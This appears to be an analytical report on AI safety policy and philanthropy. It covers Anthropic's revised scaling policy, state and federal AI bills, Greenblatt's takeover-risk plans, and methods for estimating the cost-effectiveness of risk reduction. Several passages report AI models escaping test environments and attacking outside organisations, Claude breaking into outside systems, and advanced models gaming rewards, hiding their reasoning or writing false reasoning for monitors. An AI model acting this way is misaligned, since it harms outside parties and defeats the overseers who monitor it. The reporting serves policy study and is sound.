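The episode is good evidence that a developer will act on an uncertain test result when the precaution places a reasonable burden on its operations, as Anthropic says the ASL-3 protections did. The result was still uncertain nine months later. Quick tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, and a large laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Anthropic notes that more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

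### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The table shows the main changes, which Williams and Freund describe in more detail.

| Situation | Before | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections are not ready in time. | Anthropic pauses, unless the exception for rivals applies. | Anthropic makes no promise to pause. It explains any decision to go ahead in a public Risk Report. |
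| State-backed hackers might steal the weights. | Anthropic plans stronger security for more capable models. | Anthropic recommends this security to the whole industry. |
| A model can do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. | Anthropic makes an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. | This threshold no longer exists. The next one is AI that fits two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. |
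| Anthropic sets safety goals. | The goals come from what would keep risk low. | The goals are "ambitious but achievable", and Anthropic publishes its progress but isn't bound by them. |

Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to try to match any rival that had better ones at a similar cost. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

It gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had left a "zone of ambiguity" in which nobody could show that a model was safe or that it was dangerous. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Third, no single company could achieve some of the higher protections alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

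Karnofsky adds that the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Its leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready without a pause that could last for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore badly damage the company. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but did feel enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds. An if-then commitment can thus make a test less trustworthy, because the people who interpret the result are affected by what it triggers.

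He also doubts that pausing alone would persuade anyone else. While the evidence is ambiguous, a pause would look like a false alarm, and some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. Williams and Freund partly disagree. They think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have led others to act. A Risk Report that admits to unacceptable danger while justifying a release will not have the same effect.

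### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects the criticism. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" in the text. Hubinger now replies that the conditions were clear and that he never said Anthropic would not change them. Several people also remember assurances that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities, which it later did.

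Habryka nevertheless agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that people had relied on it, in some cases to justify working at Anthropic. Mowshowitz likewise prefers that the company back away from the policy openly rather than quietly, but concludes that outsiders should now treat Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent.

This seems right for any promise that would stop a company from competing. Karnofsky does not expect any frontier company to pause or slow down much because of a policy like this one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". No company ever had to choose between pausing and breaking the original promise, so nobody knows what would have happened, but the company that took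 the idea most seriously withdrew the promise before it faced that choice.

A forecaster's probability that developers will act on an unfavourable finding should therefore depend on what the finding calls for. The optimist's 80 percent may be reasonable if it calls for an affordable filter, and the sceptic's 10 percent if it calls for a pause of a year or more. Both figures are guesses, but Anthropic's record supports a large gap between them.

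### Releases that companies delayed, and warnings they set aside

Some safety decisions fall between adding a filter and pausing for a long time. In October 2026, Dario Amodei answered criticisms from the safety advocate Nathan Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying the model Mythos and adding strong biological safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these steps were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act. A delay shows that the company was willing to wait, but not that it waited because of a test result.

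OpenAI set aside a warning from its own employees. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations, including the AI startup Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

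凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times investigation, reports that after the attacks OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause was too short to stop OpenAI from competing, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by November. The sequence still matters for anyone funding evaluations, because employees had warned about the monitoring while it could still have been fixed, and the company slowed down only after outsiders had been harmed.

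A company can also acknowledge unfavorable evidence but explain it away. After Claude broke into outside systems, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later retreated from that explanation, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

By November the doubts had spread to the release of any frontier model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who describe a debate at both companies. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can safely release the strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. The sources say that training by trial and error makes models better at cheating for rewards. The most advanced models sometimes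 hide their reasoning or write false reasoning for the people monitoring them.

Employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profit over safety. These sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of the staff. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and had delayed the start of training one recent model to improve security. In their replies, both companies treated a slower pace as a real possibility.

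One option under discussion is to keep the best models for internal use. That would remove the risk of public misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that internal models are not automatically safe. Keeping models internal would also weaken every rule that applies at release. Calvin complains that the framework Anthropic wrote to satisfy new laws contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

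### Four state bills

When companies would lose too much by keeping a promise alone, the usual answer is to make the promise a legal requirement. California's legislature tried this first with Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100m to train. Before passing it, legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, partly at Anthropic's request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

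| Bill | Outcome | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. |
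| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year. |

The laws that passed mostly require companies to disclose what they do. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from an early version of SB 53. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's office got that rule removed in negotiations and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10m to $1m. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. A company of that size could easily pay the fine, so it will probably comply more out of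 concern for its reputation than to avoid the fine.

Illinois then restored some of what California had dropped. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. This supports the view that a weak law can lead to a stronger one, at least when states can build on each other's work. But none of the three laws now in force or about to take effect requires a company to stop when a test goes badly.

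### Washington and the midterms

The federal government first responded to the year's incidents with a voluntary accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the one-page document, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

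Congress has stronger proposals but has passed none. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Schiff's bill would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

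In October a draft of Anthropic's own federal bill leaked. Mowshowitz calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thinks it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that the government would have to meet an enormously high standard before it could block a model. Anthropic later promised to reword the part on state law, according to The Next Web.

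In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Technology executives and investors had put more than $100m into one pro-industry network, while Anthropic had given $20m to Public First Action, a pro-safety group. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety ones did well, and that strong legislation became much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature. However, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was one of the industry's main targets, narrowly lost.

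These results are weak evidence about what campaign money can do. Transformer found little sign that AI as an issue decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and a national swing to the Democrats would have helped many pro-safety candidates regardless of who paid for their ads.

### Who or what moved these decisions

Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar ones informed the state laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as the European Union's code of practice for AI. Amodei says the company played a key role in SB 53, when doing so was politically dangerous, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Williams and Freund, who don't work for Anthropic, also say company frameworks served as a foundation for these laws.

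The content of the laws supports this account. They require companies to publish frameworks, which the leading companies were already doing, and leave out most measures that no company had adopted voluntarily. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that officials care enormously about whether a safety measure is feasible without slowing the industry. If that is right, voluntary practice makes a law easier to pass but also limits what the law will require.

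Research influenced SB 53 more directly. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the regulation of frontier AI, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, drew on their report for SB 53. Advocates had already made frontier AI a political issue in California by getting SB 1047 through the legislature. SB 53 might have failed without either the research or the advocacy, so it is impossible to say how much credit each deserves.

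The governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025, before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems, so those incidents cannot explain either law. They are a much better explanation for what OpenAI and the White House did in September 2026, because both acted within months of the attacks, after years of internal warnings had achieved little. But the accord also shows that an incident achieves little by itself. The White House asked for auditing and outside evaluators, which people in AI safety had been developing for years, and left the companies to enforce the terms themselves.

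In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka estimates that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went into if-then commitments, including both the evaluations that could trigger them and the promises about what would follow. He thinks people should instead have told officials that progress was already too fast and asked for limits on computing power. Another commenter thinks he exaggerates the share. Karnofsky replies that there has been roughly no appetite for limiting the size of training runs, so he considers the disappointing record of if-then commitments an even worse sign for campaigns to pause now.

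When Anthropic changed its policy, Hubinger wrote that its theory had always depended on regulation, and that regulation had become extremely unlikely. Within ten months, Illinois had required audits and members of Congress had drafted bills that would let the government block a model. Nobody knows whether those bills will pass, but a strategist who had assumed in February that the politics would not change would have given up on regulation too early. Another commenter argued that political will depends partly on the companies, whose leaders could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

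### Choosing a plan to fit the political will

Political will can change this quickly, so anyone proposing a strategy should state how much of it the work needs. Greenblatt's five plans for addressing AI takeover risk offer a way to do this.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | The major powers, through a strong international agreement | A long slowdown with very large investment in safety |
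| B | The US government, which treats a lead for American companies as a top security priority | One to three years to work on misalignment |
| C | The leading company, but not the government | A few months, paid for out of the company's lead |
| D | A team of perhaps 10 to 30 people inside a company that is not very concerned | Whatever the team can do with little computing power and few concessions |
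| E | Almost nobody | Very little |

Work on AI risk can reduce the risk under a given plan, such as by developing a monitoring method that needs few enough resources for the team in Plan D to use, or it can make a better plan possible. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of takeover is 68 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan E, so an advocate who moved one percentage point of probability from E to A would reduce the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. Most campaigns will at best move the world from one plan to the next better one, which reduces the risk by less.

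The sorting also shows which work would be wasted if the people doing it misjudged the politics. Techniques for verifying a treaty are most useful in Plan A. Government evaluators matter most in Plans A and B, but someone has to train them before a law passes. A safety method that doubles the cost of running a model might suit Plan C and be useless in Plan D. An inexpensive method is a safer choice in this respect because people can use it under almost any plan.

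For most of 2026, events fit Plan D better than Plan C. OpenAI's executives put the release date ahead of better monitoring, and Anthropic withdrew the promise that came closest to guaranteeing Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a technical plan for Plan C, assumes that the leading company will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. OpenAI's pause in training makes this assumption more believable than it was in February, though it took an attack on outsiders to prompt the pause. The evidence for Plan C would be stronger if a leading company stopped for months because of a test result alone and published the result so that others could check the reason.

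## Estimating how much risk a strategy removes

Greenblatt uses five plans to estimate how many percentage points of takeover risk a better plan would remove. A donor could divide a strategy's cost by the percentage points it removes, then use the cost per point to compare a new test, a new law and a training programme directly.

### What 0.01 percentage points should cost

People who make this calculation usually ask what it costs to remove 0.01 percentage points of existential risk, the chance of extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future. In 2021 the researcher Linch Zhang asked how much funders in effective altruism should be willing to pay for that. Zhang suggested about $100m, or perhaps $300m if the opportunity was time-sensitive. At $1bn, Zhang leaned towards not funding the work yet, but thought it deserved research and seed money. Sempere (2022) took $100m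 to $1bn as the acceptable range in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*.

If a funder is willing to pay $100m to lower the risk of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, a $10m grant has to lower it by 0.001 percentage points, which means a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the funder is willing to pay $1bn for the same reduction, a one in a million chance is enough. Nobody could detect an effect of either size afterwards.

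The table shows some of the ways people have tried to set the price. The figures in the second row are only illustrative.

| Approach | Working | Price of 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| Value the lives of people alive today. | 0.01 percent of 7bn people is 700,000 lives, at $5,000 each. | $3.5bn |
| Suppose funders spend all their money and remove all the risk. | $10bn ÷ 1,000, if the total risk is 10 percent | $10m |
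| Imagine that funders lose some of their money. | Losing $2bn raises the risk from 10 to 10.13 percent. | $154m |
| Start from a belief that these grants save lives 10 to 100 times as cheaply as global health grants. | 800,000 lives at $42.50 to $425 each | $34m to $340m |

The first row estimates what the reduction is worth, and the others estimate what it would cost funders. A donor who can get the same reduction elsewhere for $100m would be wasting money by paying $3.5bn, however many lives are at stake. The last row is circular, as the person who calculated it said, because it assumes the cost-effectiveness that a donor wants to find out.

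Answers also depend on how the question is worded. One respondent first thought $50m, if well directed, was a fair price for the reduction, but halved the figure after considering whether they would give up $50m of existing work for it. In 2022 Zhang added that there were more reasons to think the original cost estimate was too low than too high, and worried that people would base large decisions on such rough numbers.

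### Multiplying guesses

To use any of these prices, a donor also needs to know how much risk a particular grant removes. The usual method is to multiply guessed probabilities for the links in the grant's theory of change.

Suppose a $10m programme would remove one percentage point of risk if five things all went right, and the donor thinks each has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, given that the earlier ones went right. The chance that all five go right is then between 0.03 percent (0.2⁵) and 7.8 percent (0.6⁵), a 243-fold range. The programme would therefore cost between $1.3m and $313m for each 0.01 percentage points of risk it is expected to remove, which could be far below Zhang's $100m standard or about three times as much.

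The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. If each true probability is equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the product will be between about 0.16 and 1.6 percent nine times out of ten, which is still a tenfold range. But the errors probably aren't independent. Someone who is too hopeful about whether executives will read a report is likely to be too hopeful about whether they will act on it, which makes the extremes more likely.

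Sempere tried the method on GovAI, whose research at Oxford had received one of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants. The chain had these steps:

- There is a 12 percent chance that somebody builds AGI before 2030.
- If so, there is a 30 percent chance that it happens in Britain.
- If so, there is a 90 percent chance that DeepMind builds it.
- In that case, GovAI's work raises the chance that it goes well from 50 to 55 percent.

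Multiplying 0.12, 0.3, 0.9 and 5 gives a reduction of 0.16 percentage points. Sempere's published answer is 0.081, apparently because the calculation also multiplied by the initial 50 percent. Sempere then replaced the single guesses with ranges, such as 1 to 30 percent for AGI before 2030 and 0.1 to 10 points for GovAI's effect. The published average for this version is 0.52 points, but the ranges give an average of about 0.05. With both results corrected, the second estimate is about a third of the first, rather than six times as large.

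These slips are easy to make, and readers can find them only because Sempere showed the working, an advantage of explicit chains that Sempere also points out. But the true effect of GovAI's work is unknown, so no later event could have revealed that an answer was ten times too high.

Even at 0.05 points, GovAI's work would be worth $500m at Zhang's lower price, while the 2018 grant cost $429,770. Sempere concluded that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity if the estimate was right. This depends mostly on the five-point improvement, which Sempere chose largely because Allan Dafoe had gone from GovAI to a senior strategy job at DeepMind. Sempere could imagine a better estimate being below half a point. The calculation also includes the value of all GovAI's work, though the grant paid for only part of it. But it leaves out field-building, which Dafoe thought provided most of the value of governance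 research.

### How many times better is one grant than another?

Evaluators who cannot say how much risk a grant removes may still be able to say that it did ten times as much good as another. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, argues that comparing two items is a more concrete question than asking what a single item is worth. A funder choosing between grants needs only the ratios. The ratios also stay the same if the unit changes, for instance if the funder decides that the future is worth more than it had thought.

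Sempere first tested the idea on research papers and posts, in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022). Six researchers each spent an hour or two comparing 15 works, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable the first was as the second. It gave one work, the reference, a value of 1 and calculated the others' values from the chains of comparisons linking them to it. If one chain put a work at 60 times the reference's value, another at 20 times and a direct comparison at 25 times, the app took the geometric mean, about 31.

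Estimating the same ratio by several routes also lets researchers check their judgments for consistency. One researcher judged work M to be twice as valuable as L, L to be 100 times as valuable as K, and K to be twice as valuable as J. These judgments imply that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but when the researcher compared the two directly, the estimate was 33 times. Another researcher, who was trying to be consistent, still had one pair whose ratio was 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

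The researchers mostly agreed on how to rank the works but not on how much more valuable one was than another. One researcher rated the best work about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, while another rated it about four trillion times as valuable. With differences that large, two people with the same ranking could divide a budget very differently.

Later in 2022 Sempere applied a revised version to the nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. Six evaluators, chosen from friends and colleagues with some knowledge of the field, estimated how much good each grant had turned out to do compared with the others. They gave ranges this time, and most of them used two methods. One was the app. The other was a tree, in which they compared each grant with a typical grant of its kind, and then compared the typical grants with a year of work by the alignment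 researcher Paul Christiano. (One evaluator guessed that such a year lowers existential risk by 0.03 percentage points, so even this method can lead back to a price.)

The two methods often gave contradictory answers. Five evaluators used both on all nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 cases an evaluator's two 90 percent ranges did not overlap. Each evaluator then made a best guess from both sets of answers. One attributed 71 percent of the nine grants' total value to GovAI's grant and 21 percent to a scholarship for two students. That left about 8 percent for the other seven grants, which together cost about $3.6m. By this evaluator's judgement, GovAI's grant did about 75 times as much good per dollar as those seven did on average.

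The evaluators then discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. These were their final ranges for GovAI's grant, when all nine were worth roughly 100 units together:

| Evaluator | Range for GovAI's grant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 48 to 90 |
| 3 | −16 to 54 |
| 4 | 41 to 124 |
| 5 | 23 to 233 |
| 6 | 20 to 180 |

Sempere describes the estimates as mostly in agreement because the ranges all overlap. But the first is wide enough to overlap almost any range, and the second and third overlap only from 48 to 54. The third evaluator also thought the grant might have done harm. Discussion can make people's estimates converge because they learn the same facts or because they defer to each other, and Sempere treats the convergence as only weak evidence of accuracy. The evaluators had also read a briefing that contained some of Sempere's opinions.

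We can learn little from these results about governance as a strategy. The evaluators judged in hindsight, knowing what GovAI's staff had gone on to do. The evaluator who most favoured GovAI gave less than a third as much credit to another governance grant of about the same size, for the Wilson Center's seminars on AI policy. If grants of the same kind differ this much, which organisation gets funded may matter more than what kind of work it does.

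The experiment took 20 to 40 hours in all, or about three to five hours per grant. At that rate, one or two full-time staff could evaluate every grant in effective altruism. Sempere recommends this quick method for minor decisions and explicit chains for important ones.

### What experts expect precautions to achieve

A larger group of experts might at least average out individual errors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method. In this method, people answer anonymously, see everyone's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

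The experts considered 24 risks from AI, but rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

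| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5 percent | 12 percent | 44 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 percent | 12 percent | 43 percent |
| Power centralisation | 18 percent | 11 percent | 39 percent |
| AI misalignment | About 17 percent | 9 percent | 47 percent |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 percent | 7 percent | 58 percent |

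The experts expected ordinary precautions to roughly halve several serious risks, though they still put all 24 risks above 5 percent. This is some evidence that some affordable precautions would help. It does not show which ones to fund, because the experts rated an unspecified bundle of measures. One may have imagined mandatory testing, another better security and a third an international agreement. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring people on numbers, and acknowledge that this adds noise. They did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

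The large fall for competition is not clear evidence for governance, because some experts may have assumed that the bundle would include binding rules, while others may have thought that developers would behave better. A donor also cannot apply Zhang's price to these percentages, because a $100bn loss is far less serious than an existential catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

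A smaller set of interviews did ask about particular kinds of work. The interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what it had done. Eight brought up technical solutions, seven regulation, and six the spread of safety tools and a safety-minded culture among AI developers. Four mentioned a better scientific understanding of AI, and three slowing AI development. Two others said they were not enthusiastic about regulation, and one opposed slowing development.

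Five of the eight people who chose technical solutions favoured thorough testing of frontier models, partly because regulators could use the tests to enforce rules. When the interviewer asked which research would reduce the risk most, six people named mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, although two others were sceptical of it. Four named tests of a model's outward behaviour, and four named governance research. Ajeya Cotra, who supported behavioural tests, thought they might provide up to 85 percent of what was needed and doubted there was time for the breakthroughs interpretability required.

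These counts don't reliably measure support for each strategy, because the interviewees were an informal selection, many gave several answers, and someone who did not mention regulation may still have favoured it. The counts also may not reflect how much risk a strategy removes, because the question assumed success. If developers test their models thoroughly in most futures that go well and also in most that end in catastrophe, testing would appear in many success stories without having changed much. A treaty might be very effective and still rarely come up, because few people expect governments to sign one.

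### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the risk twice, once assuming a policy is in place and once assuming it isn't. The difference is an estimate of how much risk the policy removes.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, did this for epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kill more than 100,000. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about the risk in 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

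| Situation | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumptions about AI | 0.3 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. | 1.25 percent |
| The same, but AI companies guard against jailbreaks and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. | 0.4 percent |

In a world where AI gives non-experts this much help, the safeguards remove about 0.85 percentage points of risk a year. A donor can use this figure to start estimating a campaign's cost-effectiveness. If $20m raised the chance of having both safeguards in place by five percentage points, it would lower the annual risk by about 0.04 points, at a cost of roughly $4.7m per 0.01 points. However, this is the cost of reducing the risk of a terrible epidemic, and very few such epidemics would threaten humanity's survival. The forecast also covers technical safeguards and a law together,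 so a donor cannot use it to decide how to divide money between them.

The difference between forecasts of risk with and without a policy may also misstate the policy's effect. Governments may pass a screening law because an attack has nearly succeeded, and forecasters who imagine a world with the law may also imagine the danger that led to it. Their estimate would then understate how much the law helps. If they imagine an unusually competent government that is also doing many other useful things, they will overstate it. It would be better to ask forecasters about two worlds that are identical until the vote on the law.

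The experts were also wrong about the pace of AI. Most participants did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert had said this ability would raise the yearly risk to 1.5 percent. Active Site, a research group, later ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results, and their estimates moved closer together. They said a fivefold improvement in a future trial would go with a doubling of the risk.

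Answers like these help show what a test is worth, since a test that could double or halve the estimated risk might change which safeguards a government adopts. It is less clear whose estimates to use. Superforecasters, who have strong general forecasting records, predicted the trial's results better than biosecurity and virology experts did. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

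For AI catastrophes in general, the closest recent forecasts assume a given speed of AI progress rather than a given policy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 10 percent if AI progresses rapidly until 2030 and 2 percent if it progresses slowly.

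The eight-point gap is better treated as a rough guide to how much could be at stake than as the benefit of a successful campaign for a slowdown. AI might progress slowly because the technology turns out to be difficult, and a slowdown imposed by law could have quite different effects. For instance, companies might keep working in secret or move abroad. A campaign that made the slow scenario one percentage point more likely would therefore not necessarily remove 0.08 points of risk.

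The same survey can replace a guess about one step in a longer chain of events. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An evaluator whose theory of change depends on a government blocking a dangerous model could start from that figure, although a government that acts once may not act on the next bad evaluation result.

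### Missing catastrophes and lasting disagreements

All these methods assess only catastrophes that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is the main weakness of AI risk analysis, since nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has imagined. They propose having one team write detailed stories of possible disasters while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates each one's likelihood and damage. The teams would repeat the process to expand the list of known dangers.

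American insurers do something similar for terrorism. The government has described a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta to them, specifying the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of radioactive material, and asked how much they would have to pay. An insurer knows which buildings it covers near that corner, so it can calculate most of the loss. Underwriters would have much less information to work with for an AI system that escapes human control. The proposal would probably produce a better list of dangers, but their probabilities would still be guesses.

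More evidence may not bring these guesses together soon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it each spent 25 to 100 hours examining their disagreement. The median pair was 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found, which will be known by 2030, would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

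*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reached a compatible result by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over current facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

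A donor's estimate of existential risk from AI matters more for deciding whether to fund AI safety than for choosing between safety programmes. Suppose a programme would remove one-hundredth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent will expect the programme to reduce it by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $2bn at Zhang's lower price. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent will value the same programme at $10m. They will disagree about whether to fund AI safety at all, but if they agree that a second programme would remove one-fiftieth of the risk for the same money, both should prefer the second.

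## Choosing when the estimates cannot be trusted

A donor who funds the programme with the highest estimated risk reduction should expect it to reduce risk by less than estimated. This is true even if the estimates are right on average.

### The optimiser's curse

Every estimate contains some error. The programme with the highest estimate may well be good, but its estimate is also more likely than the others to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In one of the paper's examples, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is, on average, 0.85 too high.

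The overestimate grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. If an evaluator compares nine equally good grants and a typical error is a factor of ten in either direction, the top-ranked grant will typically look about 30 times as good as it is. The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ a lot, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of their original figures.

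The curse also favours the options people understand least. An estimate for a treaty campaign could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, while an estimate for a test of a model's safeguards might be wrong by a factor of three. The campaign is much more likely to get an extreme score, high or low, and donors notice the high ones. Avoiding numbers does not help. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons of funding opportunities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

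### Shrinking the estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a correction in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics. The donor starts with a prior, which is a belief about how much good such options usually do and how much they vary. The donor then averages the prior and the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

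corrected value = (m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

Here m is the prior mean and s its standard deviation, while x is the estimate and e the standard deviation of its error.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. One option has an estimate of 10 with an error of 3, so its corrected value is (1 + 10/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9), or 1.9. A second option has an estimate of 4 with an error of 0.5, so its corrected value is (1 + 16) ÷ (1 + 4), or 3.4, which makes it the better choice. Cutting both estimates by 90 percent to be cautious would have kept the first option ahead.

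The result depends on how much the donor thinks options vary.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate of 10, error of 3 | Estimate of 4, error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

A donor who thinks that some AI safety grants are vastly better than others should therefore shrink a high estimate less. The right prior is hard to determine. For a treaty campaign, it could come from lobbying campaigns, arms control or AI safety grants in general. Karnofsky thought that formal priors usually leave out too much, and he preferred to state an intuition openly.

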